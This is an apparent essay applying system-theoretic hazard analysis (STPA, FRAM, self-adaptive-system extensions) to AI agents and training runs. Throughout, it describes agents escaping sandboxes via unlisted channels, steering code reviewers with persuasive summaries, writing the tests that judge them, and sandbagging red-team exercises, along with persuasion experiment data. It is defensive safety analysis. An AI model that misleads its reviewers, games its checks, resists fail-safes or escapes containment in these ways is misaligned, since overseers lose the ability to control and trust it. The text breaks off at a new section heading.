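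No table could have covered what the model would do after it got out. A public chatbot is a new actuator, because the model can send it requests, and a new sensor, because the model can read its replies. The rest of the internet offers far more than 20 further tools, and the analysts couldn't have asked four questions about every website. They could still have written constraints for ending the run and for tracing what the model had reached.

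The *STPA Handbook* claims that STPA can identify, early in development, "unknown unknowns" that engineers used to find only in operation. This is about half right for the September incident. With STPA, analysts could have learned that a gap in the filter would be dangerous and that the shutdown needed a backup, but they would still have had to search the network to find the gap.

OpenAI later did such a search, using its strongest models to test its strengthened containment. *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the models found new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that should have been isolated. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published eight days after the September breach, OpenAI called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It conceded that matching the rigour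 of aviation would be hard because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. Lists of channels have the same problem, because a more capable model may find a way out that its predecessor missed, even if nobody has changed the network.

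## When the agent influences its own controllers

A backup key lets the agent reach one more service below it in the control structure. The people above the agent can still supervise it once they know about the key. If the agent changes how those people make decisions, the diagram may look the same, but the controls in it no longer work as the company intended.

This is a different problem because STPA relies on a hierarchy in which commands go down and feedback comes up. In the coding example, the reviewer can reject the agent's change. The agent has no command that overrules the reviewer, but it writes the summary that the reviewer reads.

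### A control action that points upwards

Suppose the agent has learned which kinds of summary win approval. It then meets all four of Ashby's requirements for control: a goal (a merged change), a way to affect the reviewer (the summary), a way to find out the result (the reviewer's decision) and a model of what this reviewer tends to check. The reviewer still holds all the authority but has become a controlled process. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* cites a general term for this from earlier work, "control inversion".

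The control hierarchy has become circular. The company considers the change safe because the reviewer approved it, and the reviewer approved it because the agent described it as safe in its summary. To break the cycle, the reviewer needs evidence that was not written or selected by the agent.

Feedback in any control loop is meant to influence the controller. A thermometer influences a thermostat, and that isn't normally considered a loss of control. Feedback starts to work as a control action when something selects it for its effect on the controller, which doesn't happen with a thermometer's readings. It can happen with an agent's feedback even if the agent has no plan to influence anyone. For example, if a company trains an agent by rewarding changes that reviewers approve, the training may favour persuasive summaries as well as good code.

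Even a truthful summary can make a reviewer's process model wrong. Suppose one change in 100 is harmful, and an honest agent warns about 80% of harmful changes in its summaries and never gives a false alarm. When its summary contains no warning, the chance that the change is harmful falls from 1% to about 0.2%. An agent that writes to win approval leaves out every warning, so the chance stays at 1%. A reviewer who still trusts the summaries will put it at 0.2%, underestimating the risk by a factor of five.

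The agent can also resubmit a harmful change each time a reviewer rejects it. If the reviewer catches nine harmful changes in ten, the agent will need ten attempts on average to get one approved. An agent that learns from the rejections should need fewer.

Confusing commands with feedback, which Leveson and Thomas consider a minor mistake, matters more here. The usual questions about feedback would find a summary that is missing, late or false, but they don't prompt the analyst to ask what the summary does to its reader. If the analyst draws it as a control action over the reviewer, the four standard questions do:

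| Way of being unsafe | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Not given | The agent does not report in its summary that the change removes a check on customer data [H-1] |
| Given | The agent gives the reviewer a long list of true but minor points when the change exposes customer data [H-1] |
| Too early, too late, out of order | The agent submits its summary before the test results are ready, when the change erases records [H-1] |
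| Ended too soon, kept up too long | The agent keeps resubmitting a harmful change in new words after reviewers have rejected it [H-1] |

An analyst still has to decide when to draw an upward arrow from the agent to its controllers. One test would be to have the agent summarise a change that lacks a necessary check for several reviewers whose habits it knows. If it mentions the missing check only to reviewers who would have found it anyway, it is influencing the reviewers. The test could miss this influence if the agent recognised that it was being tested.

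### The explanation that comes with the code

An ordinary STPA would record a false summary as misleading feedback. Carlucci and colleagues include this as a scenario type, where the source of the feedback generates false or fabricated signals. They link it to three unsafe control actions, in all of which people fail to stop or correct the agent. They don't link it to approving a merge, because their diagram has no such control action.

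This record leaves out summaries that mislead without being false. Carlucci and colleagues found that problem by using another method, safety researcher Erik Hollnagel's Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM). FRAM looks for ways ordinary variation in the work of people and machines can combine to cause an accident even when nothing has failed. The analyst describes the work as a set of functions, notes which outputs feed which other functions, and asks what happens when several of them are barely acceptable at the same time.

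Of the six functions in their model, the decision to merge is the most exposed. The reviewer relies on the developer's submission, the agent's code and explanation, the company's review rules, and a risk score from the monitoring system. But the monitoring runs after the agent's session ends, so the score may arrive after the merge. In that case the reviewer has only the rules, the developer's implied endorsement, and whatever the agent wrote. The endorsement may be weak evidence, since developers often approve some of an agent's changes automatically while they work.

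Carlucci and colleagues call the resulting pattern "rationale-anchored review". The reviewer reads the agent's explanation before or alongside the code, then checks whether the code does what the explanation describes, which is easier than checking whether the code is safe. They argue that giving reviewers more time would not solve this, because the explanation anchors careful reviewers too.

One of their own safety constraints shows how easily an STPA could miss the pattern. It requires that people can see critical monitoring data in a form that automated components have not exclusively filtered or interpreted. Giving a reviewer the full text of the code seems to satisfy this constraint. But if the reviewer reads the agent's summary first, it can determine what they look for, even though the agent has hidden nothing. A stricter constraint would require the reviewer to record a judgement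 of the code before opening the summary.

Nobody outside the companies can tell how strong the anchoring is. FRAM is meant for work the analyst has observed, but Carlucci and colleagues had only public documents. They say confirming the pattern would take operational data that only the developers have.

### Persuading the people in charge

The agent might also argue its case directly, in comments on a rejected change or in chat with an engineer who can extend its permissions. If it persuades someone to make an unsafe decision, STPA would record a flaw in that person, either a wrong process model or a bad decision rule. Carlucci and colleagues' closest scenario type is over-trust, for which the obvious remedy is to train the person. If the agent has been cultivating that trust, training does not address the agent's behavior.

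*Using STPA to Inform Developmental Product Testing* (Montes, 2016) added social and organisational influences to STPA's analysis of controllers and introduced "Explicit-Influence Maps" to show them. Montes developed these maps for testing in the US Air Force. An analyst could draw the agent on such a map as one of the influences on the reviewer, though the map would not show how strong that influence is.

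The best evidence on how persuasive AI can be comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with either an AI model or a human persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted about a neutral topic. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

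| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Many people switched sides, which the averages don't show. Among those who at first opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI raised donations by an average of 21.3 pence, while professional canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence.

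The AI seems to have been more persuasive because it could produce more material. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human length and speed, it did as well as the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones did. The share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the other party had lied.

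For the coding example, this suggests a testable constraint that the agent's summary must not exceed a set number of words. The limit would help, but an AI with limited length still argued as well as a debating champion with 16 hours of paid preparation, and few code reviewers are used to facing arguments that good.

In a follow-up five to ten months later, the effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline does little to make merges safer, because the reviewer decides within minutes and the code stays in place afterward.

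A second study provides contrary evidence. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they secretly instructed some of the chatbots to argue against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. Eight weeks of this shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation with another group shifted it by 0.36, about ten times as much. If the policy had been on a ballot, the shifts would have amounted to about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

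Velez and colleagues give two explanations. The first is that natural openings were rare. The chatbot raised the subject in only 3.4% of conversations and never raised it with 40% of users, even after the researchers had added features to create more openings. The second is that the message was weak, with a median of 54 words against 212 in the open conversation. Users with more openings received over twice as many persuasive conversations but were no more persuaded.

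How far either study applies depends on what the agent is trying to change. When an agent's summary argues for a merge, the agent is openly persuading the reviewer on the exact point the reviewer has to decide. The reviewer reads the summary every time, so the agent always has a chance to persuade, and the larger effects are the better guide. An agent that drops remarks about needless restrictions into its daily work with an engineer, hoping for wider permissions some day, is closer to the covert experiment, and the small effect there is fairly reassuring. But the agent would have more chances to persuade than in the experiment, because it has a natural reason to mention a restriction it has just run into.

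Neither experiment involved code, experts or an AI pursuing its own goal. Researchers told the models to persuade. The participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' study were recruited online, didn't know the persuader and had no source code to check, whereas a code reviewer can run the program. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, accepts that models out-persuade experts in studies but finds no evidence that they do so outside them.

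Reviewers may not be able to tell when an agent is steering them. Velez and colleagues found that users of the altered chatbot were slightly more likely to feel that it was biased or trying to persuade them. But in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had models argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans. People whom the model had argued towards a conspiracy theory rated it as more informative, and trusted AI more, than people whom it had argued out of one. If a company surveys its reviewers and finds that their trust in the agent is rising, it could take this as a good sign when the agent is in fact misleading them. It is better to check the agent's text because, as Velez and colleagues point out, covert persuasion has to appear in what the chatbot writes, so an outside auditor can search for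 it.

The analyst also needs to say which kinds of influence are unsafe, because a reviewer should be open to good arguments. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. This distinction works well for a short summary whose claims the reviewer can check against the code, but less well when there are many claims. The AI averaged 37 per conversation, and even if each one can be inspected, nobody has time to inspect them all.

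### Tests that the agent helped to write

The reviewer in the example also receives test results, which look like independent evidence. They stop being independent if the agent wrote the tests.

Carlucci and colleagues' other relevant FRAM pattern, "codebase saturation", describes how this happens. The agent writes code and an explanation, a developer submits them, the company merges them, and the agent reads the merged code as background for its next task. With each round, the agent has written more of the material people use to judge its work. After some months the tests, the documentation and the reviewers' idea of normal code all reflect its judgement, so any systematic bias it has is also in the tests that should catch it.

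An agent can gain influence over its controllers through small changes that each look reasonable. Suppose a team replaces a random 5% of its tests each month, with the agent writing all the replacements and a reviewer approving them. The agent will have written 46% of the tests after one year and 71% after two.

STPA would record this as a missing or broken constraint. One constraint that Carlucci and colleagues state is that people must establish and maintain the tests, monitoring tools and training data independently of the system under evaluation. If the system has influenced them, the company must detect this and quarantine the affected items until it can rebuild them from independent sources.

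If this constraint is taken literally, the company breaks it on the day the agent writes its first test. Few companies would accept that reading, so somebody has to set a threshold, and STPA doesn't supply one. The table of unsafe control actions doesn't help either, because it deals with one action in one context, while this hazard comes from the combined effect of many actions. The quarantine also gets harder the longer the company waits, because after two years there may be few people left who know what the tests looked like before.

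An AI monitor or reviewer may not restore the independence. In the composite company, an AI model screens code changes before a person sees them, but Carlucci and colleagues warn that two language models may share blind spots. Suppose the tests and the AI reviewer each miss one flaw in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, one flaw in 100 gets past both. If they miss the same flaws, one in ten gets past both, so the second check adds nothing.

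The three routes can also reinforce each other. The 2026 essay *Engineering a Safer World* describes loss of control as a series of breaches, each making the next easier, rather than one decisive event. In the coding example, an anchored reviewer approves weaker tests, the weaker tests produce a clean record, and a manager assigns fewer reviewers because of that record. The manager is a level above anyone the agent deals with directly and may never have read anything it wrote.

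### Subordinates who know more than their managers

A defender of STPA could reply that none of this is unique to AI. People in organisations also write reports about their own work for managers who know less about it, and some of them lie. Leveson (2003) nevertheless applied STPA to a public water system, including its organisational and social components, and used the results to guide the design. *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements*, a presentation on the method, lists management, social interactions and culture among the things that must together keep a system safe.

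An agent that writes its own summary is in much the same position as a plant manager who writes the plant's inspection report. Known remedies in companies include sending an inspector who doesn't answer to the manager, barring the person who orders a payment from approving it, and protecting employees who report wrongdoing. An analyst can draw all of these as controllers and feedback channels. The chief executive in Barrett and colleagues' analogy depends on such arrangements.

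This is a convincing defence of the notation, since STPA has never required subordinates to be honest or less expert than their managers. But the same remedies may not be strong enough for AI agents, because they depend partly on facts about people.

The most obvious difference between an agent and a dishonest manager is speed. The manager needs time to build a false story, and an inspector can arrive in the meantime. Carlucci and colleagues observe that an agent's output is as variable as a person's but comes at machine speed and scale, without the social accountability that restrains people.

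Scale also matters because gifted persuaders are rare among employees, whereas every copy of a model has the same ability to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues made 318 estimates of how persuasive individual people were, some of them before and after coaching, and none was higher than the AI's average. If a style of summary works on one reviewer, every copy can use it. Employees are also potential witnesses, and the essay *Engineering a Safer World* points out that automating research and development removes people who might have blown the whistle.

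The third difference is optimisation. An employee might learn a manager's weaknesses from a few dozen reports a year, whereas an agent can be trained on every approval and rejection in the company. That training will reinforce whatever gets approved, including behaviour no person would have thought of trying.

Some of these differences are easier to deal with than others. A company can slow the agent down and shorten its summaries, which the experiment with the limited AI suggests would remove a real advantage. It can also avoid using reviewers' approval as a reward. It can't easily make copies of one model disagree with each other, so it would need a different model, or people, for the most important checks. The independent inspector therefore carries over well from organisations to agents, unlike reputation and whistleblowers, which human organisations rely on heavily.

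### Can analysts list the strategies of a more capable agent?

FRAM covers agents that mislead their reviewers as a side effect of training, but not agents that do so on purpose. As Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge, it assumes that people and systems are doing their best under imperfect conditions and are not optimising against the controls. Their two patterns are more plausible because they need no bad intent, but this also means that the analysis shows a mild case. A strategic agent could write its explanation to anchor the reviewer, and could bias the tests because it expects to need that bias later.

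STPA-Sec, which Young and Leveson presented in *Systems thinking for safety and security*, is a version of STPA that accounts for adversaries. The analyst still begins with losses and the states in which the system is vulnerable, and deliberately leaves tactics, such as how to guard a particular network, until later. A list of the losses a company must prevent stays current longer than a catalogue of known attacks.

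The analyst eventually needs to imagine specific attacks, and the basic method gives little guidance on how. Carnegie Mellon University's *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPASec of AIE* (2026) proposes red teaming and wargames, in which people play the attacker. Its examples include malicious prompts, images designed to fool a classifier and poisoned training data. These are all attacks on the AI by an outsider, whereas a strategic coding agent would itself be the adversary, inside the company that deployed it.

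A red team can list only the strategies it thinks of, and it will miss some of those available to a more capable agent. Similarly, anyone who could predict all of a chess champion's moves would play as well as the champion. AI companies partly address this by using AI as the attacker. The composite company, for example, tells an agent to sabotage a code change and checks whether the monitor notices. The result depends on the agent doing its best. An agent could fail on purpose to make the monitor look good, which would leave the company more confident in the monitor than before.

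Knowing a strategy may not be enough either. Hackenburg and colleagues gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with the AI that had beaten them. The debaters could read its instructions, talk to it, and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. They improved by one point, which could have been chance. They were trying to match the AI rather than resist it, so the result applies only loosely to a reviewer. Limiting how much the AI wrote and how fast completely closed the gap between it and the debaters, and didn't require anyone to predict its arguments.

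That suggests listing channels instead of strategies. The possible strategies are endless, but the reviewer in the example learns about a change through perhaps five channels: the code, the test results, the summary, the agent's comments and chat. For each channel, the analyst makes the worst-case assumption that the agent chose everything in it to win approval. If the agent also wrote the tests, the reviewer has nothing left to rely on safely. The missing constraint is that the reviewer must not approve a merge based only on evidence the agent wrote or selected.

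This constraint holds against strategies nobody has thought of, provided the list of channels is complete. It also shifts part of the problem to whoever produces the independent evidence, perhaps an engineer on another team who writes tests by hand. If that engineer uses the same agent to learn what the code should do, the evidence is no longer independent, and the reviewer cannot tell this from the test results.

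## STPA extended to systems that adapt themselves

In the examples so far, the agent changes its control structure and the analysts then correct the diagram. They could instead include the means of change in the diagram from the start, as they did in a small way by adding "acquire access" to the agent's control actions. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (Diemert and Weber, 2023) presents a fuller version of this approach for self-adaptive systems, which change their own behaviour or structure while they run.

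### Reconfiguration as a control action

A self-adaptive system consists of a managed system, which does the work, and a managing system, which reconfigures it. In Diemert and Weber's simplest example, a water heater, the managed system is an ordinary controller that regulates the temperature. The managing system changes the controller's gains, the numbers that determine how strongly it reacts when the temperature is wrong.

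The managing system follows a loop called MAPE-K, for monitor, analyse, plan and execute, with shared knowledge. Suppose water starts to flow through the heater faster:

1. A probe measures the flow, and the monitor records it in the shared knowledge.
2. The analyser finds that the current gains no longer suit the conditions and proposes others.
3. The planner chooses among the proposals.
4. The executor applies the choice through an effector, which changes the controller's settings.

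Diemert and Weber draw the monitor, analyser, planner and executor as controllers and treat the shared knowledge as their common process model. Reconfiguring the heater is then a control action, so analysts can ask the usual four questions about it. For example, it is unsafe for the monitor to update the flow too late, because the analyser may then choose gains for conditions that no longer hold and overheat the water.

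According to Diemert and Weber, most earlier hazard analyses of self-adaptive systems looked for broken parts in the managed system and assumed that the managing system would carry out its adaptations correctly. They therefore left out the hazards of the managing system itself, which is complex software that can change everything below it.

Effectors can act on sensors and actuators as well as controllers. They might change a sensor's sensitivity, or switch an actuator on or off. The extension therefore covers some structural changes, but only those involving parts the analysts have drawn. It easily covers an actuator that the designers installed and left switched off, but not the forgotten backup key, because no effector was ever meant to connect it.

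### Four types of adaptation

Once the diagram exists, the analyst classifies each adaptation by how it affects safety. Diemert and Weber proposed this classification in *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2022). Each type adds questions to the third and fourth steps of STPA.

| Type | What the managing system may do | When engineers or the system show that it is safe | Extra questions |
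|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Make changes that do not affect safety-critical functions | At design time | Could a probe or effector interfere with those functions anyway? |
| I | Choose from a fixed list of options that are safe in all conditions | At design time | Could it choose or apply something that is not on the list? Could the stored list be wrong? |
| II | Choose from a fixed list of options that are safe only in certain conditions | At design time, with a check of the conditions before each change | Could it apply an option when the conditions do not hold? Could its information be late, wrong or missing? |
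| III | Apply options that nobody listed, or that nobody could show to be safe in advance | While the system runs, before each change | All the Type II questions. Could the fail-safe come late or not at all? Are the goals outdated or in conflict? |

Analysts need a question even for Type 0 because the classification assumes that the system works as intended. Diemert and Weber give the example of a probe that is meant only to observe a controller but sends it so many requests for data that the controller's critical tasks run short of processor time.

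The type also depends on the rest of the design. The water heater is Type II because its managing system picks from a fixed set of gains whose safety depends on the conditions. If it generated new gains while running, it would be Type III. But if a separate cut-out switched off the heat at a safe temperature regardless of the gains, even badly chosen gains could not overheat the water as long as the cut-out worked, so the adaptation would arguably be Type 0. An independent safeguard can therefore spare engineers a great deal of analysis, if the managing system cannot reconfigure it.

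### Three trials

Diemert and Weber tried the method on the water heater and two better-known research systems. Delta IoT is a network of wireless sensors that reports incidents in a building to security staff, and UNDERSEA is an uncrewed underwater vehicle that collects data.

| System | Type | Hazards | Unsafe control actions | Loss scenarios | Mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water heater | II | 1 | 8 | 12 | 15 |
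| Delta IoT | III | 2 | 29 | 33 | 48 |
| Underwater vehicle | III | 3 | 45 | 60 | 50 |

The scenarios are more convincing than the counts. In one scenario for Delta IoT, radio interference stops some sensors from transmitting. The analyser proposes new settings, but the system's goals conflict, so the planner can't find settings that satisfy all of them. It sends no plan to the executor, and the network stays as it was. An incident then occurs in the building and nobody tells the security staff. Analysts who look only for bad adaptations could easily miss this scenario, because the managing system made no change.

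In one scenario, a sensor on the underwater vehicle starts taking readings more slowly. The shared knowledge contains an inaccurate model of how speed affects accuracy, so the analyser picks a speed that is too high for the sensor. The vehicle speeds up and records bad data.

The trials show that analysts can use the method, but the scenario lists are far from complete. Thomas's four classes would give four outlines for each unsafe control action, or 328 for the 82 in the table. Diemert and Weber wrote 105 scenarios, deliberately stopping after one or two for each unsafe control action and concentrating on the adaptive parts of each system.

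The researchers also chose only systems that already used MAPE-K for their trials, and they acknowledge that the method might not apply to other designs.

Nobody tested whether different analysts would get the same results, or whether the extension finds more than ordinary STPA does. Diemert and Weber suggest testing the second by having one group apply ordinary STPA to a self-adaptive system and another apply the extension, then comparing the results. They did not run this experiment, and later researchers seem to have developed other methods instead. Diemert and Weber nevertheless conclude that the preliminary evidence suggests the method is repeatable and effective. That is too generous, because they also acknowledge that results might vary widely and that the extension might not improve on STPA.

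### A broker that hands out tools

The extension suits an AI agent best when something other than the agent decides which tools it gets. Suppose the company puts a broker, an ordinary program with a list of approved tools, between the coding agent and its tools. The broker reads the task, grants the tools the task needs, and withdraws them at the end. The broker is the managing system, and the agent, its sandbox and its tools are the managed system.

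| Way of being unsafe | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Not given | The broker does not grant a repair tool when the codebase is leaking data [H-1] |
| Given | The broker grants an email tool when the agent can already read customer records [H-2] |
| Too early, too late, out of order | The broker grants a delete tool before the switch to a test database has taken effect [H-2] |
| Ended too soon, kept up too long | The broker leaves database access open after the task has ended [H-2] |

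The extra questions are also useful here. For Type I, the analyst asks whether the stored list could differ from the approved one. Diemert and Weber had data corruption in mind, but the question also applies to an agent that can edit the list. Their diagram also has an optional box for a higher-order controller, which changes the managing system's goals. For the broker, that controller would be whoever decides what goes on the list. Carlucci and colleagues found no named owner for the access policy in their composite company, so the analyst would see at once that the box was empty.

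In this method, the options considered when classifying the broker are configurations of the whole managed system, not single tools. A tool that formats code inside the sandbox may be safe in all conditions, but an email tool and a database reader are each safer alone than together. If the list has 20 tools and the broker can grant any combination, there are 2^20 configurations, or just over a million, which is too many for anyone to show that each is safe. Limiting the broker to five fixed bundles reduces the number of configurations to five.

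Many grants would be Type II. For example, a delete tool might be safe only while the agent is connected to a test database. Diemert and Weber require a check of such conditions before the change, but somebody could switch the agent to the live database soon after. The broker then has to withdraw the tool, which is a second adaptation with its own delays. If the monitor checks the connection once a minute and the broker takes seven seconds to decide and act, the agent could hold a delete tool on the live database for up to 67 seconds. An analyst should find this problem when asking the method's question about late information. The fix may be to delay the switch until the broker has withdrawn the tool.

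All this assumes that the agent can get tools only from the broker. How to enforce that is a separate problem.

### When the agent plans its own changes

The coding agent that found the backup key had no broker. It monitored, analysed, planned and executed in one stretch of generated text, and it changed its own configuration.

An analyst can still draw this with the agent in both halves of the diagram, since one component can be both a controller and a controlled process. But the boxes inside the managing system would no longer correspond to separate parts. An engineer can put a check between the underwater vehicle's planner and executor, but the agent may have no place for one before it issues the command. The agent's shared knowledge also lies partly in a trained network that the analyst can't read.

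A broker does not remove this difficulty if it grants tools based on the agent's own description of the task. The probe then reads text that the agent may have chosen for its effect on the broker, as with the summary and the reviewer. An agent that has learned which descriptions unlock the email tool is doing some of the planning itself. The broker should instead get the task description from the engineer who set the task.

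Goals are another weak point. Diemert and Weber place them in the shared knowledge, where an analyst can look them up and check whether they are outdated or conflicting. A coding agent has written instructions, but training has also shaped what it pursues. The analyst could draw the training process as a higher-order controller, with the developers' rewards as control actions. The diagram would show who influences the goals but not which goals the agent has learned.

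The most serious misfit is the fail-safe. In a Type III system, the analyser triggers it, the planner supplies a safe configuration, and the effectors apply it. The analyser and planner belong to the managing system. If the agent is the managing system, the company relies on the agent to notice that it has become dangerous and disable itself. The questions about a late or missing fail-safe still apply, but they were written for software that might be faulty rather than for an agent that might prefer to keep operating.

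The trigger and the means of stopping therefore have to be outside the agent's reach. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI now stops a training job automatically, without any input from the model, if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. But a separate stopping program is not enough if the agent can access the computer it runs on. In the tests that led to the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's models compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure.

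The company must also decide what the safe configuration is. Turning off a water heater is usually harmless, but withdrawing all of an agent's tools at once could leave a file half converted (H-3 in the coding example). A better fail-safe might let the agent finish writing the current file and nothing more, but that again leaves it some time to act.

### Hazard analysis while the system runs

In addition to a good diagram, Type III requires the system to assess each new option while it runs and add the result to a dynamic safety case before making the change. A dynamic safety case is a safety argument that changes along with the system. "Assurance case" is a broader term for this sort of argument, which may also cover reliability or security.

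Analysts apply the extension at design time, so it doesn't provide this assessment. Diemert and Weber leave run-time use to future work. Other researchers have built run-time methods, mostly based on the older techniques.

One approach stores a design-time analysis and consults it later. Diemert and Weber describe a method by Bhardwaj and Liggesmeyer that places the results of a conventional hazard study in the shared knowledge, where the system uses them to judge the risk of new configurations. A company could do the same with an STPA table. The broker would look up each tool before granting it and refuse if a listed context applied. This is fast, but it can find only dangers that analysts have already written down.

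Schneider and Trapp's conditional safety certificates, also described by Diemert and Weber, go further by having the system combine its components' certificates while it runs and check whether the current selection meets an overall safety goal. For the coding agent, an email tool's certificate might hold only if the agent cannot read customer records. The broker could then refuse the dangerous pair without anyone having examined a million configurations. However, somebody has to write a correct certificate for each tool, and a key in a settings file has none.

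ENTRUST is closer to what Type III requires. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (2017) describes how it checks the managing system at design time and the managed system's current configuration at run time, then feeds both results into a dynamic assurance case. The paper assumes that the controlled system and its requirements are correct, which is reasonable for a vehicle that engineers have already tested. With a broker, however, the managed system includes the AI agent, which is the part the company most doubts.

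A different line of work updates how much confidence to place in an existing argument. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) offers one such method and traces the idea of dynamic safety cases to Denney and colleagues, who in later work used counts from operation to revise probabilities. Suppose the company believes that the broker makes one wrong grant in 1,000, and gives that belief the weight of 1,000 observed grants. In the next 1,000 it finds four wrong ones. The revised estimate is

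(1 + 4) / (1,000 + 1,000) = 0.25%

This is two and a half times the original figure, and it may invalidate a claim that depended on the broker. But the calculation counts only detected errors. An agent that uses an unknown channel adds nothing to the count, and the estimate looks better with each day without a detected error.

Updating a safety case revises confidence in existing arguments, while repeating the hazard analysis looks for dangers that those arguments don't cover. An agent with a new tool needs both, but the published methods are much stronger on updating safety cases.

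STPA can at least show where to start reviewing a safety case when an assumption fails. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* describes how to build a safety case from the elements of an STPA, so that each claim about a hazard rests on particular control actions. If the agent turns out to have the backup key, the assumption that every transfer passes through the sandbox fails. An engineer can trace that assumption to the claim that work does not reach data outside its task, and see that the claim is no longer supported. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) mentions a related method, ReASSURE, which marks the parts of a case that an update has affected and uses the cost of new evidence to help decide what to redo first.

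A language model could perhaps do the missing hazard analysis, answering the four questions about a new tool in seconds. Its answers would be hard to trust unless a person checked them, for the reasons discussed with the 250 generated scenarios. If the model were a copy of the agent, it might also miss the same hazards as the agent.

Recent work treats these problems as unsolved. In *Modeling Safe Adaptation Spaces for Self-Adaptive Systems Using Contextual Safety Concept Trees*, Kreutz, Weiss and Trapp (2025) call the safety verification of self-adaptive systems an unresolved research challenge. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that certification based on a snapshot taken before deployment is poorly suited to systems that change, and that researchers still need principled rules for how new evidence should alter an assurance case. *Bridging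 Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) uses run-time analysis to trigger adaptation in an example system, but the analysis uses attack and fault trees rather than STPA.

### Whether any AI deployment meets Type III

The underwater vehicle meets the central demand by generating new configurations and verifying them while running. It verifies them with probabilistic model checking, which calculates how likely a model of the system is to reach given states. This works because a configuration consists of things like a speed and a choice of sensors, whose effects engineers can model. Nobody has a comparable model of what a coding agent would do with an email account.

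No AI company has publicly shown that it assesses an agent's new capabilities in this way. OpenAI calls even ordinary safety cases for its training runs an "aspirational north star". *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜, describes OpenAI guidelines that contain some of what such an assessment would need. Someone outside the training team writes a dissenting report on each safety case, and any senior leader who reviews the case can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the safety case, the company must start a plan to pause all affected runs.

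The last two rules resemble a Type III fail-safe, and they don't depend on the model's cooperation. But people review the safety case before a run starts or continues, and an agent can change its own structure many times during the run. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) similarly argues that assurance cases traditionally assume a fairly stable product whose changes people manage, while autonomous AI systems may change faster than anyone can maintain the argument by hand. It also recommends recording which authority people have delegated to the system and which events would invalidate the case. A record like that would have helped the operator who saw the agent reading a new database and could not tell who had allowed it.

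For now, a company is better off avoiding Type III adaptations than trying to meet the requirements for them. Training without internet access removes a vast number of options that nobody could assess in time, and a broker with five bundles limits the agent to a list of tools instead of an open set. Both measures make the agent somewhat less useful. However, they restrict only the changes that the company permits, and the September breach was a change that OpenAI had not permitted. An agent that finds a gap in the filter has made a Type III adaptation without a run-time assessment, whatever the diagram shows.

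## When a loop that changes itself can be proved stable

Control theory has methods for proving that a loop keeps working while its controller changes. In *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, Eslami and Yu (2026) use concepts from control theory to describe AI agents. They ask whether a process still settles after a disturbance when an agent keeps changing how the process is controlled, which is a narrower question than the one STPA is used to answer.

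An ordinary stability analysis assumes a fixed controller and tracks only the state of the process, such as the temperature of the water in a heater. Eslami and Yu also include the agent's choices in the state: its parameters, its goal, its active tools, the workflow that connects them, and its current controller. When the agent changes its workflow, the system moves to a different state of the same model, whereas an analyst using STPA would have to redraw the control structure diagram.

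### Five levels of authority

Eslami and Yu sort agents into five levels according to which of these choices the designers let them make at run time. The examples below apply the levels to software agents.

| Level | What the agent may change while it runs | Example | What engineers must analyse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; it follows preset rules | A program runs the tests whenever a file changes | A fixed loop, or one that switches by a known rule |
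| 2 | Numbers within a fixed design | An agent adjusts how long it waits before repeating a failed command | A loop that varies over time |
| 3 | Which ready-made controller, goal or tool to use | An agent picks either a fast or a careful language model for each task | A loop that switches at moments the agent chooses |
| 4 | How ready-made parts fit together | An agent decides in what order to connect a search tool, a code writer and a test runner | A loop whose internal structure changes |
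| 5 | The goals, workflows and controllers themselves, within limits that people set | An agent writes a new tool and sets itself a new sub-goal | A loop with configurations that nobody listed individually |

The levels measure authority rather than ability, so a very capable model that is only allowed to follow preset rules is still at Level 1. They also describe the authority designers meant to grant, which may not match what an agent does. The coding agent that found the backup key changed its own set of tools, regardless of the level its designers intended.

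### Two good controllers that fail together

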